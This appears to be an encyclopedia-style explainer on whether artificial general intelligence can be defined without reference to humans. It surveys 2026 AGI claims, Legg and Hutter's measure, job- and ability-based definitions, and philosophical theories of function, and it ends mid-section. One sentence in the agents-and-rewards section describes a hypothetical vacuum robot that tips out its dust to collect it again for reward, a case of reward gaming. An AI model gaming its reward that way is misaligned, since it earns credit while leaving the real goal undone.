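# Defining artificial general intelligence without reference to a human task or human cognition

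## What would it mean to define AGI without mentioning humans?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle many kinds of problems, unlike a program that does one thing, such as play chess. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser traces the term to a small community of researchers who worked through the lean years of the 1990s, before business leaders took it up. Most current definitions compare the machine with human work, abilities or level of performance. A smaller number are meant to avoid this comparison by referring instead to a purpose that minds serve or to success across a wide range of situations.

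The lack of an agreed definition of AGI drew wide notice in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether this model qualified. He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, in a post mostly about the number of Nvidia chips behind the model. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and journal, points out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

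Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, now that no contract with Microsoft depended on the term, a "mission concept or spiritual concept." TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recalls that Huang had already declared AGI once that year, in March, and had called the milestone senseless in August. According to 许's *黄仁勋：AGI已到来！*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of the AI companies, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Without a definition, the dispute can't be settled, because Marcus and Huang could agree about every result the model had ever produced and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

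### Tasks, abilities and level

Journalists supplied the definition that the two executives had left out. *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* (2026), a wire story in Times of Oman, describes AGI as a hypothetical AI able to match or surpass human cognitive abilities across any intellectual task. The definition includes a set of tasks, a set of abilities and a level of performance, each of which can be defined in terms of humans.

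A definition of AGI can rely on humans for the tasks, the abilities or the level of performance it requires. OpenAI's 2018 charter takes its tasks from humans, describing systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work," which is work people do for pay. A definition can take its abilities from humans by requiring a machine to have each part of the human mind as psychology describes it. For example, it could require all five abilities covered by the Stanford-Binet intelligence test: fluid reasoning, knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual-spatial processing and working memory. Google's definition takes its level from humans, requiring a system to be "at least as capable as humans" on most cognitive tasks. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that such wording leaves open which human is meant: the best at each task, one picked at random, an average, or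 humanity as a whole.

A definition of AGI that does not refer to humans has to leave them out of the tasks, the abilities and the required level of performance, because removing them from one can leave them in another. "Factor any 300-digit number within a day" sets a level without mentioning a person, but a person chose the task. "Learn any game as fast as a ten-year-old" leaves the choice of games open but sets the level by a child's speed.

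### Why anyone would want this

The main reason to define AGI without mentioning humans is that machines need not resemble people. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter make this point at the start of *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which contains the best-known definition of this kind. They write that a machine can have a body, sensors, means of communication and surroundings totally unlike ours, and they want a measure that covers humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs with no body. Animal research shows how easily a test designed around human senses can mislead. Rats learn some relationships much more readily by smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who uses a visual test may wrongly conclude that a rat is stupid.

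Tasks that are hard for people can also be trivial for a computer. Human intelligence tests include repeating back a string of digits because children's ability to do this correlates with their other intellectual abilities. Even a very limited computer can do it perfectly, so we learn little about the computer from its score.

Comparisons with humans are also a problem for measuring machines that surpass people. An IQ score shows how far someone is from the average of a group, which is set at 100. Legg and Hutter argue that a relative score like this would work badly for machines, because some might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average would move with every advance in technology. They therefore want an absolute scale. The leading chess programs, for example, all beat every human player, so ranking them requires some measure other than comparison with humans.

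Ben Goertzel, an early adopter of the term AGI, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," since nothing suggests that humans are as intelligent as anything can be. Musser adds that level and breadth are separate dimensions. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. If that is right, a definition that demands human-level ability adds a requirement beyond generality.

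### McCarthy's "not yet"

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence," wrote a set of questions and answers about the field for lay readers, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* In it, McCarthy (2007) asks whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that does not relate it to human intelligence. He answers "Not yet," explaining that researchers could not say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent, because they understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence and not others.

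This answer is slightly puzzling, because a few lines earlier McCarthy had defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." That definition does not mention humans, and McCarthy applies it to people, many animals and some machines. But it does not specify which goals count, in which parts of the world, or what makes one computation more intelligent than another that reaches the same goal. McCarthy cared about the last question. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level, he writes, but they used only some of the mechanisms that a human player uses and made up the difference with enormous amounts of calculation. McCarthy thought this showed how little their designers understood.

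Legg and Hutter's paper is dated December 2007, a month after McCarthy last revised his page, though they had published a short account of their measure two years earlier. They judge an agent by what it achieves, regardless of how it works inside, so whether they met McCarthy's demand depends on whether results are enough. Someone who thinks a giant table of memorised chess moves would have no intelligence, however well it played, will say they did not. The natural reply is that such a table wins only at chess and would score poorly on a measure taken over enough unfamiliar situations. This reply depends heavily on the range of situations included.

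### Agents, environments and goals

The literature uses a few terms for these ideas, and a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate most of them. An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. The vacuum cleaner senses bumps and dust, and it moves. The agent's *environment* is everything it interacts with, described by how those things respond to its actions. For the vacuum cleaner, this is the flat, including the table leg that causes a bump when the machine drives into it and the owner who moves the chairs. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on its history so far, such as "after a bump, back up and turn left."

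A *task* is an environment together with a standard of success in it. For a vacuum cleaner, the environment might be a flat and the standard might be that nearly all of the floor is clean within an hour. Changing the standard, say to near-silence after ten at night, makes it a different task. A *goal* is an outcome that the agent acts to bring about, here a clean floor. A *reward* is a number sent to the agent that measures how well it is doing, perhaps the grams of dust it has picked up in the last minute. An agent can receive a high reward without achieving the goal. A vacuum cleaner that tipped out its own dust and collected it again would receive plenty of reward but leave the floor no cleaner.

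Researchers use rewards anyway because some subjects can't follow instructions. Nobody can explain to a rat what an experiment requires, so the experimenter gives it food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter use rewards in their formal measure because they cannot assume that a machine understands instructions either. They acknowledge that this mixes solving a task with finding out what the task is, so an agent with a low score may have failed at either.

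A *narrow* system, such as a pocket calculator, succeeds at one task or a few similar ones, while a *general* system succeeds, or can learn to succeed, in many different tasks or environments. A pet dog is fairly general by this standard because it finds its way around a new house, works out which cupboard holds the food and learns which visitors will throw a ball. Generality comes in degrees, and the word "general" doesn't specify how much of it a system needs to qualify.

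### Name a purpose, or name a range

One way to define AGI without mentioning humans is to name a single purpose that minds serve, such as survival, reproduction, happiness, power or prediction, and call a system intelligent to the extent that it achieves that purpose. The other way is to allow almost any goal and call a system intelligent to the extent that it succeeds, or quickly learns to succeed, in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter take the second approach. Their formula adds up an agent's expected reward over every environment a computer could simulate, giving more weight to simpler environments.

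A definition of intelligence based on its purpose need not mention humans, even though people find candidates for that purpose by studying existing minds, above all human ones. How someone reaches a definition is not part of the definition. William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century what a heart does, largely by cutting open animals, but "a device that moves fluid by mechanical action" mentions neither hearts nor animals and describes a bilge pump equally well. If studying human brains showed that their purpose is to predict, we could define a system as "intelligent to the extent that it predicts what it will observe." A biologist from another planet could apply that definition without knowing that humans existed. Legg and Hutter use a similar method. They collect experts' informal definitions of human intelligence, extract what these have in common, and restate it mathematically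 for arbitrary machines.

A reasonable test of any proposed definition is whether someone can apply it without relying on any fact about humans. A definition based on prediction passes, but one based on happiness passes only if someone can say what happiness would be in a system with nothing like human feelings.

A definition can pass this check and still depend on humans. Brains do many things, and somebody has to pick one of them as the purpose. If they pick it because humans value it, then humans have determined the content of the definition even though its wording doesn't mention them. The same worry applies to a definition based on a range of environments, since somebody has to decide which environments count and how much weight each one gets.

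A definition of AGI can also depend on humans through its threshold. A measure of intelligence gives a degree, so calling a system AGI requires a cut-off. If the cut-off were whatever score humans happen to get, the definition would contain only a number, but that number would have been chosen because of humans. The second was defined in a similar way. Physicists define it as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from the caesium atom, which involves no reference to the Earth, but they picked that number to match the old second, which was a fraction of the Earth's year. The second still works well, so a cut-off chosen this way could be useful too, but the resulting account of general intelligence would not be independent of humans.

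### A definition is not a test

A definition specifies what intelligence is, while a test estimates how much of it a system has. Legg and Hutter compare this to the difference between defining randomness and testing for it. Mathematicians have an exact definition of a random infinite sequence of coin tosses, which is roughly that it passes every statistical test a computer could carry out. Nobody can run all of those tests or look at infinitely many tosses, so a statistician makes a limited number of checks, such as counting the heads and looking for long runs and repeated blocks. The binary digits of pi pass the usual checks, but they are not random under the definition because a short program can print them. Randomness is still well defined, even though no finite set of tests can settle whether a sequence is random.

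So the objection that "no one could ever measure that" applies to a proposed test, and may not affect the definition behind it. It is also a mistake to treat a test as a definition. In Alan Turing's test, a machine tries to pass as human in a typed conversation. McCarthy calls the test one-sided because a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but an intelligent machine could fail if it knew too little about people to imitate one. That weakness is tolerable in a test, but a definition based on it would deny intelligence to every animal that can't hold a typed conversation.

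In one set-up, GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games without instructions. The AGI Society notes in a review that the organisation running the benchmark warns against treating such a result as proof of AGI. The society also found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

Legg and Hutter set out what they want from a definition, and their requirements come down to four:

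- Validity: it should capture what people recognise as intelligence, including the human kind.
- Precision: it should be formal and objective enough that two people who apply it to the same system get the same answer.
- Breadth: it should not depend on particular senses, surroundings, goals or hardware.
- Measurability: someone should be able to turn it into a practical test.

These criteria conflict. IQ tests are repeatable and predict school results well, but they can't measure a fly's intelligence. A formula that covers every computable environment is broad and precise, but no computer can calculate its exact value. Validity is probably the hardest criterion to assess without relying on human judgment, because we can only check whether the definition gives the right answer in clear cases, and humans judge which cases are clear.

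## Can AGI be defined by what humans do or how well they think?

*Human-referenced definitions*, which take their tasks, abilities or threshold from people, are as old as the term AGI. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed." Legg coined it independently in 2001, and it became the title of a book by Goertzel and Pennachin. The book described AGI without mentioning people, as an ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, with some self-understanding and self-control. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, recounts this history but calls human capabilities "a key reference point."

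### Jobs and percentiles

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. A program passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's sample of jobs from an American job-listing service, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer and marriage counsellor. Nilsson answered colleagues who might think the test too hard by pointing out that humans do all of these jobs.

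Nilsson also relaxed the test so that machines need only be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone uses them for it. One reason was that many jobs would disappear, as making buggy whips had. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post by MIRI, a research institute that studies advanced AI, suggests testing this by listing economically important jobs, producing a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial licence, and counting how many a machine passes.

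OpenAI's charter also relies on work, but it requires a system to outperform people, and to do so at most economically valuable work instead of every job. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, like that economic value offers a yardstick, but point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object that the charter treats other kinds of work as less valuable. For example, it counts looking after a neighbour's child for wages but not looking after one's own. OpenAI now seems less attached to the idea. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus more on the present than the charter did.

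Morris and colleagues, who also worked at Google DeepMind, propose a scheme that does not depend on pay. They rate a system by its breadth, which is either narrow or general, and by how well it performs on most tasks within that breadth. The tasks for a general system are non-physical ones that people value, including learning new skills. Above ordinary software there are five levels of performance, and each refers to people:

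| Level | Performance required | A narrow system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early program that followed typed instructions about blocks |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
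| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. In 2023 the paper placed ChatGPT at "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) build on this scheme in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains, they criticise it for treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

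The percentile scale cannot rank systems on tasks that no human can do. Morris and colleagues give communicating with animals as a possible example, and say that any system with this skill would by definition outperform every human. A machine that understood one whale call and a machine that held long conversations with whales would then both be rated superhuman.

### Ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It breaks this down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the theory over more than a century by giving people many tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together, a technique called factor analysis. For example, people who do well on one vocabulary test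 tend to do well on another, so psychologists attribute both scores to a shared ability.

The definition has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. Each ability has smaller parts with points of their own. General knowledge, for instance, consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture at 2% each. Many of the questions are easy for people. One asks whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and another asks for the larger of 5.11 and 5.9. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

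| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

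Newer models have overtaken both, but the scores show how the method works. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they could not keep learning and had to relearn the context in every interaction.

Burnell and colleagues also divide cognition into ten abilities. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and a large sample of people, and calculating the percentage of people the system outperforms at each ability. This produces a profile of ten percentiles instead of a single score.

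The best argument for both papers is that humans are, as Hendrycks and colleagues write, "the only existing example of general intelligence." If there is only one clear example, copying its whole profile is a cautious way to avoid leaving out something essential. The definition is also practical to apply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well various definitions could settle a claim that AGI has arrived, rates this type of definition highly because it draws on a century of work on test construction and specifies which humans it refers to. Applying the definition also gives a clear result: the systems tested in 2025 did not pass.

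Gary Marcus, a co-author of the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, prefers this approach to economic definitions. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he notes that the iPhone has earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI, and that counting displaced jobs mixes facts about wages and capital with facts about cognition. But a precise definition settles a dispute only among people who accept it. Johnson reports for the University of California, San Diego, that four scholars there concluded that current language models already are AGI "by reasonable standards."

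### What tests made for people assume

The total score depends on choices that facts about human cognition don't determine. Marcus calls the weights fairly arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable, and they warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it had no long-term memory storage.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this problem by averaging the scores differently. The calculation raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. This gives the ordinary average when p = 1, and the lowest scores matter more as p falls towards zero. A system with nine perfect scores and one zero gets an overall score of 0.9 to the power 1/p, which is 90% when p = 1, 81% when p = 0.5 and about 35% when p = 0.1. The rationale is that a severe weakness in one area usually impairs a person's overall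 functioning.

Yet people can be generally intelligent despite a severe weakness in one area. A blind adult would score zero on visual processing and lose more points on visual working memory, so could not reach 90%. With p close to zero, the same person would score almost nothing. So even in humans, general intelligence does not require a full human profile. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they are defining human-level AI, as they say they are, but then a system could be generally intelligent without being AGI by their definition.

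Tests designed for people can also fail to show that a machine lacks a basic ability. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, explains that people design such tests to tell test-takers apart or to judge whether someone suits a task, and take for granted the basic features of intelligence that all test-takers share. Factor analysis has the same limitation because it finds abilities from differences between people, so it would not detect an ability that everyone had to the same degree. For example, a machine might not know that a cup still exists when someone puts it behind a box. Nearly every adult knows this, so psychologists would learn almost nothing about differences between adults by testing it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this problem by including tests of whether a system notices implausible events in a video.

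Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition will probably not matter for artificial systems, and that those systems will probably have cognitive processes that humans lack. Their framework seems reasonable as a starting point for evaluation. To define general intelligence, though, it would need a reason for including its ten abilities other than that humans have them.

### Is there a list of human tasks?

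Nilsson's remark that humans do all of those jobs is true of humanity but probably not of any individual. MIRI doubts that any one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs, though an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. It is hard to find even one demanding task that everybody performs. Conversation comes close, but people converse in different languages and nobody speaks all of them.

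The set of human tasks also changes. Morris and colleagues mention people who write and sell prompts for image generators, a trade that did not exist when Nilsson drew up his list. Under the charter's definition, a system could also stop being AGI without getting worse at anything, because a machine can change what work is worth. Suppose a system outperforms people at work that makes up 60% of the economy's value, and competition then drives down the price of that work until it makes up only 30%. The system would no longer meet the charter's requirement of outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

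The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu develops this point using minor languages in an essay for The Hinternet (2025). He starts from a common definition of AGI as an AI that can perform any intellectual task that a human can. One such task is speaking Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers, most of them in Uzbekistan. In March 2025 ChatGPT was bad at Karakalpak and related languages, and sometimes presented Turkish examples as belonging to them, so by that definition it was not AGI. But Karakalpak has no sharp boundary with neighbouring languages, and there may be a village whose speech nobody has classified as Karakalpak or anything else, yet speaking as that village does is also something humans can do.

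Groups smaller than a village also have their own ways of speaking. Smith-Ruiu imagines five-year-old twins who call cows "bows" to watch their mother's face change, and lovers who say "cleepy" for "sleepy." No list could include every such usage. Smith-Ruiu argues that a task doesn't become more real because more people perform it, so counting Russian but not the village's speech is a political decision. One answer is that someone could quickly adapt the AI to the village's speech. Smith-Ruiu replies that by the same reasoning an AI that knew only English would already be AGI, since someone could adapt it to Russian.

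In a second essay for The Hinternet, written after readers responded, Smith-Ruiu considered a better definition, under which AGI need only be able in principle to *learn* any intellectual task that a human could do. It would not have to know Karakalpak in advance if it could work out the sounds and grammar when it encountered the language, as a human linguist might. Smith-Ruiu accepts that this avoids the original objection, but complains that people who talk about AGI say "can" when they mean "could," and then think only of the tasks of educated office workers, leaving out other things humans do, such as the secret rituals of a healer in Madagascar.

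The learning version seems to answer the argument from minor languages. A stranger who joined the twins in the car would learn "bow" within a minute. A machine that never hears the word lacks access to the family, but that doesn't mean it is unable to learn. Smith-Ruiu's own worst case supports this, since in it total surveillance lets AI pick up every private joke and play along.

Other writers had already defined AGI by learning. In 2015 Murray Shanahan described it as AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human," in a passage that Morris and colleagues quote. Read literally, this includes a machine that can learn as wide a range of tasks as we can, even if none of them are tasks humans do. We would then have to compare the breadth of two ranges that don't overlap. Counting the tasks would not be enough, because the count depends on how finely we divide them. For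 example, speaking the Turkic languages could count as one task or dozens.

### Which human?

Burnell and colleagues are unusually specific about which humans they mean, so Fletcher and Khan's complaint that definitions leave this open does not apply to them. They compare systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. One of their example systems scores above this group's median at all ten abilities. Fewer than half of people would match it, although it sounds like an ordinary person. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median at all of them, but scores on mental tests tend to rise together, so more people would be. Another example system reaches the 99th percentile at everything, which few people could do, if any.

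The "well-educated adult" of Hendrycks and colleagues is similarly demanding. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, which is much more than a college degree requires. Morris and colleagues define their higher levels by comparison with people who have the relevant skill, so the comparison group changes from task to task. The most demanding definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes in a survey, requires an AI to perform all human cognitive skills better than "the smartest humans."

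Human performance also depends on what tools people have. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people being compared may use tools, including AI. They think it may be fair to compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is how people now drive. That comparison makes sense for deciding whether to allow the car on the road, but it is odd in a definition of intelligence, because a better driving aid would raise the standard and could make the same car look less capable than it did the year before.

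### Are humans general?

Definitions of AGI that refer to humans usually assume that humans have general intelligence. Roman Yampolskiy rejected this assumption in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), arguing that AGI and human-level AI differ because human intelligence is not general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make a fuller case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want the field to pursue adaptable but specialised AI instead of AGI.

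Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world. Walking feels easier than chess because people's ancestors depended on it, but chess proved much easier to automate. They question whether even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess, since an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. People can't match some abilities at all, such as a bat's echolocation. Goldfeder and colleagues think people feel that their intelligence is general only because they can't perceive what they are missing.

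The chess example is weaker than it looks because it shows that humans are not very good at chess by the standards of computers, while generality is about breadth. Chess had no role in human evolution, yet millions of people have learned to play it, and some of them wrote the programs that beat Carlsen. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves say that people can quickly learn a wide range of incredible things, so much of the disagreement is about whether a wide range is enough to count as "general." It usually is in ordinary English, where a general store is one that sells many kinds of goods but not every kind.

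Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is semantics, and reply that semantics matter when defining the goal of a whole field. Researchers who believe that humans are general may settle for imitating humans and neglect useful tasks that no human can do. This is a good reason not to limit AI research to human abilities, but it doesn't show that people lack general intelligence in the ordinary sense.

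Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly to LeCun in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence and called brains "extremely general." He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a brain, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory), could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed, saying "Demis is right," according to Webull, an investment platform.

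Hassabis's claim is plausible in principle. Someone with unlimited paper and patience could follow any computer program by hand, including one that tries rule after rule until one fits the data. But a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could do this too. If the ability to learn anything computable in principle made brains general, it would make laptops general as well, and nobody thinks an ordinary laptop is enough for AGI. The difference between people and laptops has to be in what they can learn with the time and memory they actually have. Goldfeder and colleagues' main reply is that, under these real limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

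### Counting the problems

An example shows how tiny the sliver is. Suppose someone describes mushrooms by answering ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cap has spots. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible descriptions. A rule for which mushrooms are safe to eat gives a yes or a no for each description, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. That is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

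A person could still follow any one of these rules by writing all 1,024 answers on a few sheets of paper and looking them up. Memory becomes a problem only when there are more questions. With 100 yes-or-no questions, the list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰, far more than all the computers on Earth could store. A memory of N bits can be in at most 2ᴺ states, so it can distinguish at most 2ᴺ rules. There are 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules for 100 questions, so any existing brain or computer can represent only a tiny fraction of them.

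Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction, but the result applies to every finite machine. If it shows that humans aren't general, nothing else could be general either. They more or less accept this, and reject as infeasible any definition that covers everything computable, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem (roughly, that no learning method is best for every problem). We could stop using the word "general" for this reason, or we could use it for something less than everything, as people already do.

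The count also includes a huge number of rules that nobody could learn from examples, however intelligent. Suppose a learner has seen the right answer for 1,000 of the 1,024 mushrooms. That leaves 24 unknown answers, so 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, fit everything the learner has seen. For each remaining mushroom, half of these rules give "safe" and half give "poisonous." If every rule is equally likely, the learner can only guess, so failing to learn such a rule would not be a sign of low intelligence.

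Real mushrooms of the same species share much of their chemistry, so knowing that some are poisonous is useful evidence about the rest. The problems people face in science, engineering and daily life usually have patterns like this, and a count of all possible rules gives no information about how many patterned problems humans can learn.

Goldfeder and colleagues could still be right about the patterned problems. The rule for perfect chess is simple to state (examine every possible continuation and choose a move with the best guaranteed result), but nobody can follow it. Many other patterns may be simple to state but too much for human memory or senses. To find out how general people are, we would need a way to choose problems that doesn't favour the ones people notice. Choosing problems that "matter" would not be enough if that meant the ones that matter to humans.

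### Humans as an example

Humans can also help define AGI without being the standard for it. People learn chemistry, musical notation and air traffic control, none of which existed when human brains evolved. Chimpanzees, our close relatives, are clever in many ways but learn a far narrower range of things. Something about human minds must account for the difference. We can call that capacity "general intelligence", even though we don't yet know exactly what it is, and then ask whether a machine has it too.

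People used the word "water" in this way long before they knew any chemistry. They could point to rivers, rain and wells, and they meant whatever those things were mostly made of. Chemists later found that it was H₂O. This let people recognise water in forms unlike the original samples, such as the ice in a comet. It also explained why pure alcohol is a different substance from water, however similar they look, and why the mud in a river is not part of the water. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the example famous in the 1970s, when he argued that the meaning of such a word depends partly on what the samples really are.

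Humans are like the river in this comparison. They have general intelligence, but they also have two eyes, a need for sleep and a working memory that holds only a few items. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that because humans are the only example of general intelligence, its definition should require the whole human profile, which is like requiring water to contain the same mud as the local river. We can study humans to learn about general intelligence, but we still have to find out which of their features are essential to it.

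If we use humans only as an example, a machine can have general intelligence without performing at a human level. It could be worse than people at nearly everything and still learn an enormous variety of unfamiliar things. Morris and colleagues allow for something similar with "Emerging AGI," which requires only about the performance of an unskilled person over a wide range of tasks. A system could also outperform experts at a thousand jobs because its designers had prepared it separately for each one, yet lack the ability to learn another job. It would do very well on Nilsson's employment test without the ability to learn that makes humans an interesting example.

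The comparison with water is limited because chemists could check what many samples from different places had in common, while we have only one species that is clearly generally intelligent. This makes it hard to tell which human features are essential and which are incidental, like mud in water. There may also be no single capacity to find. In the nineteenth century, a chemist discovered that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Human general intelligence could likewise be several capacities that happen to occur together in people. A machine could then have one without the others, and we could not decide from the human example alone whether to call it AGI.

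## Does human cognition have a purpose, and is it survival or reproduction?

If we knew what human cognition was for, we could separate its essential features from the incidental ones, as we can for the heart once we know it is a pump. *Cognition* is what a system does with information to control its behaviour, including perceiving, remembering, learning and reasoning. Philosophers and scientists have several theories of what gives something a purpose, or *function*, and these theories imply different purposes for the same mind.

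### What gives a mind a purpose

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether human beings have a function, as carpenters and tanners do. Eyes, hands and feet each have one, and he suggests that a whole person does too. He looks for something peculiar to humans, so he rules out nutrition and growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves an active life of reason. Just as a good lyre-player plays the lyre well, a good human lives by reason well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, the argument relies on the biological claim that humans are the only species with a rational soul in addition to the lower capacities.

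Aristotle's argument is hard to extend to machines because it finds the human function by ruling out everything that humans share with other things. If a machine could reason, we would have to rule out reasoning too. His answer is also nearly circular as a basis for defining intelligence, since anyone unsure what intelligence is will be equally unsure what counts as reasoning well.

Most modern theories of function don't look for anything peculiar to humans. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Godfrey-Smith, in *Functions*, calls this formula's simplicity its most striking feature. The formula explains why hearts are for pumping blood and not for making a thumping noise. Hearts do both, but animals have them because they pump blood. Christopher Boorse showed in 1976 that the formula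 is too broad. Suppose a hose leaks gas, and the gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend the hose. The leak is still there because it knocked out the scientist, but nobody would call that its function.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid such cases by appealing to natural selection. The *selected-effect function* of a trait is the effect for which natural selection kept it. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) describes an organ's function as, roughly, something its ancestors did that helped spread the genes responsible for it. On this theory, a diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, because earlier hearts pumped. Millikan extends the theory to artifacts by giving them *derived* functions, which come from whatever produced them. A can opener gets its function from its makers' intentions, so it is for opening cans even if it is made too badly to open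 them.

Millikan accepts that, under this theory, if scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of you, its heart and brain would have no function, because the double has no history. She compares the double to fool's gold, which has the usual signs of gold without being gold. That may be right about purpose, but it is less plausible about intelligence, because the double could do your job and solve a crossword, and most people would call it intelligent.

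*Functional analysis* (Cummins, 1975) argues that functions explain how a larger system does something, not why a part is there. One of its examples is the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from some freshwater protozoa and keeps them from bursting. Marine protozoa also have the vacuole, though they face the opposite problem, so Cummins doubts that expelling water explains why protozoa have it. Defenders of selected effects can reply that they explain why a trait is common in a population, which selection does influence. On Cummins's account, a part's function is its contribution to whatever ability of the whole we want to explain, so pigeons' wings would still be for flying even if flying stopped helping pigeons survive.

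The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) notes that this *causal-role* account can give a function even to a part that contributes to disease or death. The account also rules out malfunction, since a heart with a hole that can't circulate enough blood lacks that function. Millikan adds that clouds, although they have no purpose, would have the function of making rain because that is their role in the water cycle.

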